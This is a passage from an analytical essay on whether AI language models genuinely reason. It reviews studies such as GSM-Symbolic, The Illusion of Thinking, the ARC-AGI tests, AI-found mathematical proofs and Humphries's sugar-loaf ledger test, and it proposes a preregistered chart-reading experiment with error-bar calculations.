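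### New numbers and useless details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths problems, into templates. They filled each template with 50 different combinations of names and numbers to make 50 new versions of the test. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the top of the range of scores on the new versions, as we would expect if some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, scored only negligibly lower on the new versions.

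The researchers also treated the spread in scores across the 50 versions as a sign of fragile reasoning. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. But a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions, by luck alone. The spread shows that the model was unreliable, but that was already clear from its average score.

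Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%. Accuracy still suffered when the prompt included worked examples with similar distractions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The result fits that explanation well, but a model could also make this mistake while reasoning. Every number matters in nearly all school problems, so a model, like a pupil, could wrongly assume that it has to use the added information.

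These were models from 2024, and most of them were small. Even then, changing the numbers made little difference to GPT-4o, and it would be surprising if current models that can prove new theorems struggled with primary-school arithmetic. The method also becomes less useful over time, because once researchers publish a way to generate variants, developers can train models on millions of them, and the changed questions are then no newer to the models than the originals.

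### The Illusion of Thinking

Another way to change a familiar problem is to make it bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed paper from Apple, used four puzzles whose rules stay the same at every size:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.
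- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single gap. With *n* checkers of each colour, this takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement, moving only the top block of a stack.

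The researchers compared models that write out their reasoning with versions that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. Each model tried each size of each puzzle 25 times, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the thinking models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy dropped to zero.

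As the puzzles grew, the thinking models wrote more, until they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also did no better when the prompt supplied the algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's accuracy could collapse even if it used the same correct method throughout. Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model has a small, fixed chance of error on each move, each extra disk roughly squares its chance of a perfect solution. A model that solves seven disks 80% of the time would solve eight 64% of the time, nine 41%, ten 17% and eleven 3%. Such errors would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't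 help, but not why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

#### Objections and re-runs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of its writing, raised three objections. The most damaging is about River Crossing. The Apple team used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. No model could have scored above zero on those cases, so they can't show whether a model reasons.

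Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens, and the one for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the limit. This explains only the failures on the largest towers. Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list of moves needs about 5,000 tokens. He suggested that models stop early by choice, and quoted one that said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That would fit the drop in tokens, but we can't tell from a single quotation how often it happened.

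Finally, Lawsen asked several models, including Gemini 2.5, to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. But this program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could write it from memory. Success therefore doesn't separate recall from reasoning any better than the original rolls question does.

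Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues re-ran the two disputed puzzles in July 2025, and their results partly supported both sides. Models solved River Crossing for more than 100 pairs once the researchers removed the impossible cases. On Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer can't have been the only cause.

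Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant used a system of language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Several fresh runs of a model, each shown only the current position, voted on every move. The prompt contained the strategy, so the result doesn't test whether models can find a method. It does show that small errors, rather than a barrier at eight or ten disks, stop a model from carrying out a long procedure, and that a system can correct them.

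The Apple paper therefore showed that 2025 models working alone couldn't reliably execute a simple procedure for hundreds of steps. It is poor evidence that they weren't reasoning, because most people would also make a mistake somewhere if they did 1,023 moves in their heads.

### ARC-AGI

Models' training data includes a lot about Tower of Hanoi, so a bigger version of the puzzle is still a familiar kind of problem. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed the ARC test in 2019 to avoid this by using a different rule for every task. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, describes the first version, ARC-AGI-1, as 800 puzzles made of coloured grids. A typical puzzle has about three examples, each with an input grid and an output grid. The same unstated rule, such as "fill each closed shape with yellow", links every pair. The test-taker has to work out the rule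 and apply it to a new grid.

Making the rules unfamiliar did not ensure that a task required reasoning. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in the first competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, and all the entries combined solved 49%. Most of the successful entries used some form of brute-force search, trying combinations of simple operations, such as rotating or recolouring, until one reproduced the examples. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing.

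ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the tasks harder. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts, so the puzzles were fair. ARC Prize also began publishing each result's cost next to its score, because a search with unlimited spending would eventually solve the puzzles.

Gemini's score on this version rose quickly. Its Deep Think mode scored 45.1% in December 2025 when it could run code, according to Doshi (2025) in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the mode scored 84.6% after an update in February 2026, and ARC Prize verified that score.

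#### Practice on similar puzzles

By then ARC Prize had doubts about what such scores meant. Its software sends the grids to a model as arrays of numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet the staff found that Deep Think's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC's own colour scheme does. ARC Prize (2025) took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It believes that models are "overfitting" the first two versions of the test, but can't tell whether developers intended this.

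The scored tasks are private, so Deep Think could not have memorised their answers. It was more like a student who has worked through hundreds of past papers. Such a student can solve a new exam question, but their mark overstates how well they would do in a subject without past papers. ARC Prize similarly says the systems have shown some ability to adapt to new tasks, provided their training covers the surrounding domain well.

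Specialised systems add to the doubt, because they can do well on ARC-AGI-2 without being able to do much else. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a public ranking for ARC-AGI-2 in that year's competition. The winning entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private tasks, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. On ARC-AGI-1, a network called CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation tasks without any earlier training, by fitting itself to one puzzle at a time. It has only 76,000 parameters, far too few to hold general knowledge.

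These small systems show that a high score alone is weak evidence of general reasoning, even though nobody could have achieved it by looking up the answers. They don't explain how Gemini solved the puzzles.

#### Games without rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's input as a grid of 64 by 64 numbers, each standing for one of 16 colours, and a list of permitted actions. The model isn't given the rules, the goal or which parts of the grid are objects, so it has to work these out by acting and observing what changes.

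Random search beat a few of the early games, so ARC Prize made the later ones more resistant to brute force. The scoring also discourages brute force by comparing the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A score of 100% means that the model finished every level of every game without exceeding the baseline. A model that tries everything scores poorly even if it finishes, because it uses too many actions.

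The best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that much of the failure came from the test software, which discarded the model's reasoning between moves. With one setting that kept the reasoning and another that condensed the record when it grew too long, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The low scores therefore didn't prove that the models couldn't reason about anything new, as some readers had thought they did.

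ARC Prize now publishes results for both arrangements. In its standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it decides to write down. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its earlier reasoning. These are the latest scores, most of them as Faisal reports them:

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
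| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Argon's two scores are almost 48 points apart, which suggests that it can usually discover a game's rules but is worse than its rivals at choosing what to write down for later. Memory also makes a large difference for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", against 35.2% in the standard setup.

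At its highest effort and with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Astra's notes make it hard to argue that it was only producing plausible moves. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order. When it could also run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it started with a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. These intermediate steps depended on the evidence and determined the next action. The comparison is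 also a kind of check that truth directions alone don't provide.

Practice may still account for part of the rise. Some of the games are public, and developers have had months to train models on them and on similar games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes in detail one system that came near the top of the open competition. The system's agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The network's parameters don't change during a test game, so whatever the system learns about that game has to be in those files. However, one of its final entries used a network trained by reinforcement learning on earlier runs of the same software. This kind of practice teaches a model how to explore a grid game, but it can't supply the rules of a game the model has never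 encountered.

By the working definition, ARC-AGI-3 is good, though limited, evidence that current models reason about unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world, and does not consider the result proof of general intelligence.

### Gemini 4's scores and its work

Employees at Google raised the same question about Gemini 4. Google presented Argon on September 30, 2026, with impressive benchmark scores. Bloomberg then reported that people inside the company had found the model's performance in real use didn't always match those scores, and Google defended the model, according to *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026).

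Independent measurements published on October 28 gave some support to the colleagues' anonymous impressions, which are weak evidence on their own and could reflect a few bad experiences. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style work that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. Argon scored 1483, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1678. If the scale works as it does in chess, Kimi's work would be judged better than Argon's about three times in four. Carbon came closer, trailing Kimi by 69 points, which means it would lose about 60% of the time on the same assumption. Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' overall index that week.

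Carbon's gains on this test were also uneven. Its presentation rating was 293 points higher than Argon's, and its analysis quality rating was 120 points higher. Someone who judged the two models by how finished their reports looked would overestimate the improvement.

Most of the index now consists of private datasets, which makes it less likely that Gemini's scores came from memorised questions. A simpler explanation for the gap between its scores and its performance on office tasks is that the two require different things. Benchmark questions usually have one correct answer and contain everything the model needs. In an office task, the model has to find out what the client wants, notice which file is out of date and keep a long piece of work consistent. A model can reason well on benchmark questions and poorly on office tasks. The gap also varies with the type of work, as Carbon came within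 3 points of the leader in coding.

### New mathematics

A model may score well on a puzzle because its training data contained something similar. A model that solves a famous open problem in mathematics cannot have memorised the proof, because nobody had one. A proof is also hard to fake with plausible prose, since one false step is enough to ruin it. Mathematicians can also translate a proof into a language such as Lean, in which a program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem, but that is much easier than checking the argument.

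The International Mathematical Olympiad for school students is a milder version of this test, because its six problems are new each year. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think solved five of them and scored 35 of 42 points, which met the gold-medal standard. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's limit of four and a half hours per session, and the olympiad's own coordinators graded them. Google also reports gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems for its February 2026 update of Deep Think. That result is weaker evidence, because the problems and their solutions had been public for months.

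Research problems are a harder test than Olympiad problems, which have known solutions and reward techniques that contestants can practise. Google says that Deep Think has powered specialised agents for research-level mathematics. In early 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues described how one of these agents, Aletheia, worked through 700 questions listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found 137 of them fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask.

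Most of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and were often listed as open only because nobody had updated the database. Feng and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without any sign that it is doing so. An obscure open problem is therefore not a safe test of whether a model can go beyond its training data.

It is a much safer assumption for problems that generations of specialists have worked on, and in 2026 AI systems from other laboratories solved several:

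- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. It concerns networks of points and lines in which no single line holds two parts together. The conjecture states that one can always choose a set of loops that runs along every line exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because each edge belongs to two faces.
- OpenAI also produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it.
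- The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where a certain function equals zero, and it controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread out.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize connects the last two with its games, since both require a system to set goals, plan, remember and explore.

None of these proofs existed before, so the systems that found them did more than recall text. Most of the proofs probably recombine known techniques, as most human proofs do. But choosing which techniques to combine, and in which order, for a problem that experts had failed to solve is a large part of what mathematicians mean by reasoning. The written steps of a proof are also the answer itself, not an explanation added to a result the system reached some other way.

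### Did search and a checker do the work?

A better objection is that a model could produce a million attempts, nearly all of them nonsense, and a checker could discard all but the one that happens to be valid. The published proof would be correct, but it would be odd to credit the model with reasoning.

The strength of this objection depends on the number of attempts. Selecting the best of *N* complete attempts can make any particular output at most *N* times as likely, so selection contributes at most log₂ *N* bits of information. For a million attempts this is about 20 bits, while choosing a single token from Gemma 4's vocabulary of 262,000 takes 18. A proof runs to thousands of tokens, so even with a perfect checker, selecting from a million attempts supplies roughly one token's worth of information, and the rest has to come from the model.

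Selection can contribute much more information when the checker looks at every step instead of only the finished proof. If a system tried 100 options at each of 1,000 steps and the checker always picked the right one, selection would contribute up to 6.6 bits per step, or about 6,600 bits in total. Even a weak model could then make a lot of progress. Real checkers help less than this. Lean, for example, can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

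In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof tackled olympiad problems by searching for proofs in Lean, which verified each step. People had first translated the problems by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. With a second system for geometry, it reached a silver-medal standard. A year later, Google DeepMind's Deep Think did better in hours, working in ordinary language without a formal checker to verify its steps. However, it had been given a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on approaching olympiad questions, and its parallel lines of thought are a form of internal search.

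For research problems, the Erdős project has the most useful published numbers. Of the 200 graded candidates, 13 were useful answers, or about one in 15, so the mathematicians' selection contributed around 4 bits. Even counting from all 700 problems, the rate is one in 54, or less than 6 bits. Aletheia made more attempts than these counts include, but it filtered them itself before anyone saw them. The people involved did essential work in rejecting bad proofs and finding earlier ones, but they could not have produced 13 correct answers by selecting from random text.

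ARC allows a rough comparison over time. Entrants in 2020 also had a checker, because they could test a proposed rule on the examples. The best entrant used hand-written search and solved 20% of the hidden tasks. Frieder's agents also write programs and test them on the examples, and they scored 87.22% on the public ranking for the harder ARC-AGI-2. The checker stayed much the same and computers became faster, but the main change was that a language model now proposed the programs.

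Credit for the Riemann proof is harder to divide between Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge is an expert, and a good question at the right moment can contribute more than many blind attempts. The proof shows that the two could do something new together, but not how Claude would have done alone.

The objection is weak when applied to the whole system of model, search and checker. A mathematician also tries ideas that fail, tests ideas on small cases and sends drafts to colleagues. If the question is whether Gemini as a product can reason, its search and tools count as part of it. But somebody who uses the plain model with no checker, for example to get legal advice, receives the first attempt, which in the Erdős project would usually have been wrong.

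### Mostly text

Mathematics and programming are also the areas where models have been trained most intensively, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can grade the answer. ARC Prize similarly wrote in 2025 that AI reasoning had become reliable for tasks that the underlying model knew a lot about and that gave a clear signal of success. Proofs meet both conditions, so we can't be sure that a model that succeeds in mathematics will also give good advice about a difficult decision at work, a task that usually meets neither.

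Success on unseen problems carries over to pictures even less. The olympiad problems and research proofs are in text, and even the ARC puzzles are given to the model as text. A person sees an ARC puzzle as coloured shapes, but the model gets each cell's value as a number, with no blur, shadow or overlapping objects to interpret. A few months after Gemini reached the olympiad's gold standard, Gemini 3 Pro still failed most of BabyVision's tangled-line puzzles.

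## How to design a test that could decide the claim

The tests described so far used different models on different tasks, so their results are hard to combine. A more decisive test would use one model and one kind of task. Before running it, researchers would predict how the model would score if it were guessing, matching patterns or reasoning.

### Three hypotheses about one task

Suppose the task uses two bar charts about an invented company. One shows how many bicycles it sold in each of five years, and the other shows the average price. The model has to name the year in which the company took the most money from bicycles. Three hypotheses could explain its answers:

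- Wording: the model answers from the text of the question, whatever the charts show.
- Pattern: the model sees the charts but uses a familiar shortcut, such as picking the year with the most sales.
- Reasoning: the model reads both charts, works out the takings for each year and compares them.

Ordinary charts can't distinguish between the pattern and reasoning hypotheses, because the year with the most sales is often also the year with the highest takings. Suppose the company sells 40 bicycles at £300 in 2021, taking £12,000, and 30 at £350 in 2023, taking £10,500. If a researcher redraws the price chart so that the 2023 price is £500, that year's takings rise to £15,000. The right answer changes from 2021 to 2023, but 2021 still has the most sales. The charts also need a year like 2022, with ten sales at £600, so that a model can't succeed by picking the highest price.

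| | Wording | Pattern | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary charts | No better than guessing | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| No image | Same answers as with the image | Abstains or guesses | Abstains or guesses |
| Edited price chart | Same answers as before the edit | Still picks the year with the most sales | Changes to the new right answer |
| Reworded question | Answers may change | Little change | Little change |
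| Third chart added | No better than guessing | Still picks the year with the most sales | Slightly less accurate |

The third chart could show what share of its revenue the company refunded each year, with refunds large enough to change the answer. This catches a model that has learned to multiply any two charts it is given. A reasoning model would have to read 15 bars correctly instead of 10. If it was right 90% of the time with two charts, and its only errors are independent misreadings, it should be right about 85% of the time with three (0.9^1.5).

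### The protocol

The charts should be new and private. A researcher can draw the numbers at random and make each year the right answer equally often, so that the wording gives no clue. Some benchmarks already keep their material private. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes 200 private tasks, built by Google DeepMind, that require files such as engineering drawings and medical scans. Claude Fable 5.2 met 57% of the harder grading criteria, weighted by importance, and Gemini 4 Carbon met 54%. A researcher would also need edited versions of the same files to learn whether such a score reflects patterns or reasoning.

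Testers should show the model each chart several times, in a new session each time, so that it can't compare the two versions of a pair. The instructions should allow the model to abstain and state the penalty for a wrong answer. Testers should also run the no-image questions a second time and require the model to guess, because abstentions don't show what it can infer from the wording. A model that invents a chart when there is none has failed to abstain, but it might still read real charts correctly.

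People should take the test too, partly to confirm that the edited charts are readable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants often get instructions and practice questions while models get neither. People and models should get the same instructions, examples and image resolution. Each person should see only one version of a pair, because people remember the first version when they see the second.

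Finally, researchers should set their predictions before they run the test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models in invented physical worlds. Before testing, the researchers locked their predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring programs in a file, which they left unchanged even if they later found a flaw. Their software also stopped if the provider returned a different version of the model than they had specified.

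*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because a researcher can easily try many prompts and report the best one. With 11 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 43%. The paper is responding to the objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can repeat it.

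*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, published the final protocol, and then tested it on models that companies released afterwards, so the protocol couldn't have been tuned to those later models.

### Working through 400 pairs

Assume that a model using either the shortcut or the full calculation makes a slip on 10% of charts, and that it has to answer every question. The hypotheses then predict these scores on 400 pairs:

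| | Wording | Pattern | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary charts | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| No image | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Edited charts | 20% | 2–3% | 90% |
| Both versions right | 0–4% | about 2% | about 81% |
| Result that would refute it | Over 24% on ordinary charts | Over 24% on edited charts | Edited score clearly more than 10 points below ordinary score |

The pattern model gets an edited chart right only when a slip happens to lead it to the right year.

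The 24% comes from the margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent questions as

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and the 95% interval as 1.96 standard errors either side. For a score of 20% on 400 charts, the margin is 3.9 points, so a model that only guesses should rarely score above 24%. The margin is 4.9 points at a score of 50% and 2.9 points at 90%.

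The 10-point limit is a judgement about how large a drop still counts as small, so researchers have to choose it before they see the results. The reasoning hypothesis fails if the whole 95% interval for the drop is above 10 points, and passes this part of the test if the whole interval is below 10 points. If the interval includes 10 points, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the model gets 360 of 400 ordinary charts right (90%) and 336 of 400 edited ones (84%). If we treat these as two separate tests, the drop is 6 points with a margin of error of 4.6 points. The true drop could therefore be between 1.4 and 10.6 points, which leaves the result undecided.

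Comparing the two versions of each pair gives a more precise answer. Say the model is right about only the ordinary version in 32 pairs (*b* = 0.08) and only the edited version in 8 (*c* = 0.02). It is right about both or neither in the rest, and those pairs tell us nothing about the direction of the drop. The standard error is now

√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*) = √((0.10 − 0.0036)/400) = 1.55 points

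The margin shrinks to 3.0 points, so the interval runs from 3.0 to 9.0, entirely below the limit. The edit made the task harder for the model, but by less than the researchers had decided would matter. Miller recommends the same method for comparing two models on the same questions, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that it can reveal differences several times smaller than a comparison of averages can.

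Asking each question repeatedly reduces the margin of error, but only up to a point. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, and asking each question four times halves the variance. With 400 charts, this cuts the margin of error from 4.9 points to 3.5. Unlimited runs could only cut it to 2.8, because the 400 charts are still a sample of all possible charts. Treating the 1,600 answers as if they came from 1,600 separate charts would wrongly give a margin of 2.5.

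Related charts cause a similar problem. If the researchers made the 400 pairs by varying 100 originals, and the model always got all four variants right or all four wrong, they would in effect have only 100 pairs, and the margin would double. Miller found that the true standard error on one reading test was three times the usual estimate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so a stated margin of 4.9 points could be 8 to 12. It also recommends a null test, in which researchers check that their method finds no difference between two sets of answers from the same model under the same conditions.

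The most likely result is probably a mixture. Suppose the model scores 92% on ordinary charts and 62% on edited ones. Neither hypothesis alone would explain both scores. If we ignore slips, they fit a model that reasons on 60% of charts, picks the year with the most sales on 30% and guesses on 10%. We can check this explanation against the model's errors. If it is right, 32% of all answers to edited charts will name the year with the most sales, and 6% will name one of the other three wrong years. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the four wrong years, the model is probably misreading the charts.

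### Changing a step inside the model

With an open model such as Gemma 4, researchers can also test whether the takings for each year affect the answer. They would first need to use one set of charts to find where the network represents the takings for 2023, and then run the experiment on another set.

The answer for the ordinary chart is 2021. The answer for a second chart, about another company, is 2020, because that company took £20,000 in 2020 but £15,000 in 2023. The researchers copy the internal activity that represents the second company's 2023 takings into the model while it processes the first chart. If the model compares takings, it should now answer 2023, which is wrong for both charts. If it answers 2020, the researchers have probably copied the second chart's answer instead of an intermediate step. If it still answers 2021, either it doesn't use the takings or the researchers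 have changed the wrong part of the network.

Outsiders can't do this with Gemini, but they can change a written step. In the sales chart example, they can give Gemini the charts and the five totals, with one total falsely raised above the rest, and see whether it names that year or flags the error.

### Whether the score measures reasoning

Even a precise score may measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the benchmarks came with evidence that they were valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

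Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring the other skills a test requires. Their example is GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems that its designers describe as a test of informal reasoning, but that also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic. For the bicycle task, a researcher could ask for the height of a single bar, and separately give the model all ten numbers as text. If the model reads a single bar correctly 99% of the time, it will read all ten correctly about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A score of 90% on the full task would then be about as high as its accuracy at reading bars allows, and the missing 10% would not be evidence of poor reasoning.

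Another check is how scores correlate across many models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and that the pattern of correlations should distinguish them from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Scores on the bicycle charts should therefore correlate more strongly with scores on, say, planning a journey from a map and a timetable than with scores on reading handwriting. If they correlate just as strongly with handwriting scores, the benchmark may mostly measure visual perception.

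### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

A low score can also be misleading. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall but to lack the motor control to show it.

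The format of a test can hide an ability in the same way. Older image classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they gave patterns of noise seemingly bizarre labels such as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same kind of choice, people picked the machine's label more often than chance. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found a similar effect in language models. Models scored lower on four kinds of task, including analogies and judgements of grammar, when the testing method made extra demands, and the gap was largest for small models.

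People could use this distinction to excuse every failure. To prevent that, researchers should name the obstacle they suspect, remove it and test again. Firestone describes a project that did this with a chimpanzee called Nim. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

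If a model fails on the edited bicycle charts but succeeds when given the same numbers as text, it can do the calculation but can't read the charts well enough. If it also fails with text, misreading the charts can't be the whole explanation. Either kind of failure is a problem for someone who needs an answer from a photo today.

### The sugar loaf test

In October 2025, the historian Mark Humphries ran an informal test of this kind on an unreleased Google model, which he later confirmed was Gemini 3. *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?* describes how he gave the model a page from a merchant's daybook, written in Albany, New York, in 1758. One line recorded the sale of a loaf of sugar, followed by "145", a price of 1/4 and a total of 0 19 1. Humphries had asked for an exact transcription, but the model wrote "145" as a weight, "14 lb 5 oz".

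The arithmetic supports reading the quantity as 14 lb 5 oz rather than 145 lb. The sugar costs 1 shilling and 4 pence, or 16 pence, for a pound of 16 ounces, so each ounce costs a penny. At that price, 14 lb 5 oz, which is 14 × 16 + 5 = 229 ounces, costs 229 pence. This matches the ledger's total of 19 shillings and 1 penny, which is 19 × 12 + 1 = 229 pence. 145 lb would have cost £9 13s 4d.

Humphries argued that the model must have worked backwards from the total, as he had. But it could have got the right weight without arithmetic. Merchants sold sugar loaves by weight, and a loaf of 145 lb is implausible. Ounces written after pounds should be below 16, so "145" can be split into pounds and ounces in only one way. There may also be a gap after the 4, and a small mark above the 1 that could stand for pounds. A model that had learned these conventions from other ledgers could write "14 lb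 5 oz" without looking at the total. The prompt didn't mention sugar, so the ledger rules out the wording hypothesis, but it can't distinguish between the pattern and reasoning hypotheses.

Humphries also noticed this result in a single output, and in hundreds of further attempts he never got the test model again for that page. Once he had proper access to Gemini 3 Pro, he ran new tests, reported in *The Sugar Loaf Test*, and the model got the weight right in all 20 runs. But his new prompt asked it to standardise units of measurement, which was a hint that some numbers were weights. Twenty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on that page, and they are no evidence about other pages.

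His tests with invented money are more informative. He removed the unit prices from the image and told Gemini that the amounts were in "snorks", "quants" and "Kales", with 15 Kales to a quant and 43 quants to a snork. Gemini accepted this in 11 of 20 runs. In the others it objected, typically because the figures made sense only in British money. In one response, it calculated from the sale of 30 gallons of rum for £6 15s that a gallon cost 54 pence. Three quarters of a gallon should then cost 40.5 pence, and another entry listed that amount at 41 pence. In the invented money, three quarters of a gallon should have cost about 102 Kales, but the page gave 50. Gemini's objection was correct and combined numbers from two separate entries.

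For the last test, Humphries's colleague Lianne Leddy wrote out a page of six entries in another invented currency, each with something missing. The model had to work out both the currency and the missing values. Gemini did far better than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 over 25 runs each, but much of the gap came from how well the models read the page image. When GPT-5.1 got the page as text, it consistently worked out the currency and five of the six missing values. For the other, the sugar loaf, it answered "1 loaf" or "10.5 loaves" instead of 10.5 lb. That item depends on knowing how merchants sold sugar, so Gemini may have got it right because of better historical knowledge.

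Together, the tests with invented money favour the reasoning hypothesis over simple pattern-matching. But they used only two pages, and repeated runs on one page can't show whether the result holds on others. Humphries calls his sample very small and says we can't know what happens inside the model.

A few changes would make the original test much stronger:

- Use digits that can be split in two ways. "112" could mean 1 lb 12 oz or 11 lb 2 oz. At 2 shillings a pound, the first costs 3s 6d and the second £1 2s 3d, so only the total shows which is right. This price also removes the convenient match between ounces and pence.
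- Make two versions of each page that differ only in the total. A model that uses the total should change the weight, and one that relies on convention should give the same weight both times.
- Leave out the total on some pages and put an impossible one on others. The model should then say that the weight is unclear or that the figures don't match.
- Replace the sugar with invented goods and state how the merchant sells them, so that historical knowledge doesn't help.

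The pages would also have to be new. Humphries had photographed the daybook himself and was confident that no model had trained on it, but he has since posted the entry and its solution online.

### Could a lookup table pass?

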